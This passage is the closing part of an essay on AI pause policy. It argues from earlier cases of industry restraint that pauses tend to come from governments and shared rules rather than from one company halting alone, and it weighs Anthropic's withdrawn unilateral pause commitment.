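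None of these cases resembles a leading AI company stopping its main business. Such a company would be halting the work that produces nearly all its income, with no substitute, while rivals a few months behind caught up and its government worried about China. In the older cases, the companies that stopped selling a product had other sources of income, and those that depended on the product mostly kept selling it. Similarly, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone when it began to look likely that the company would have to keep that promise.

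Most of the successful restraint in these cases came from governments, regulators, scientists and public opposition, often together, and it bound whole industries. The cases therefore give advocates of an AI pause good reason to work for a common rule, but little reason to expect one company to hold back for long while the others continue.

The second conclusion would be weaker if Anthropic extended its training delay well beyond January while OpenAI and Google kept training. That would be better evidence about unilateral AI pauses than any of the cases from 1974, 1988 or 2020.
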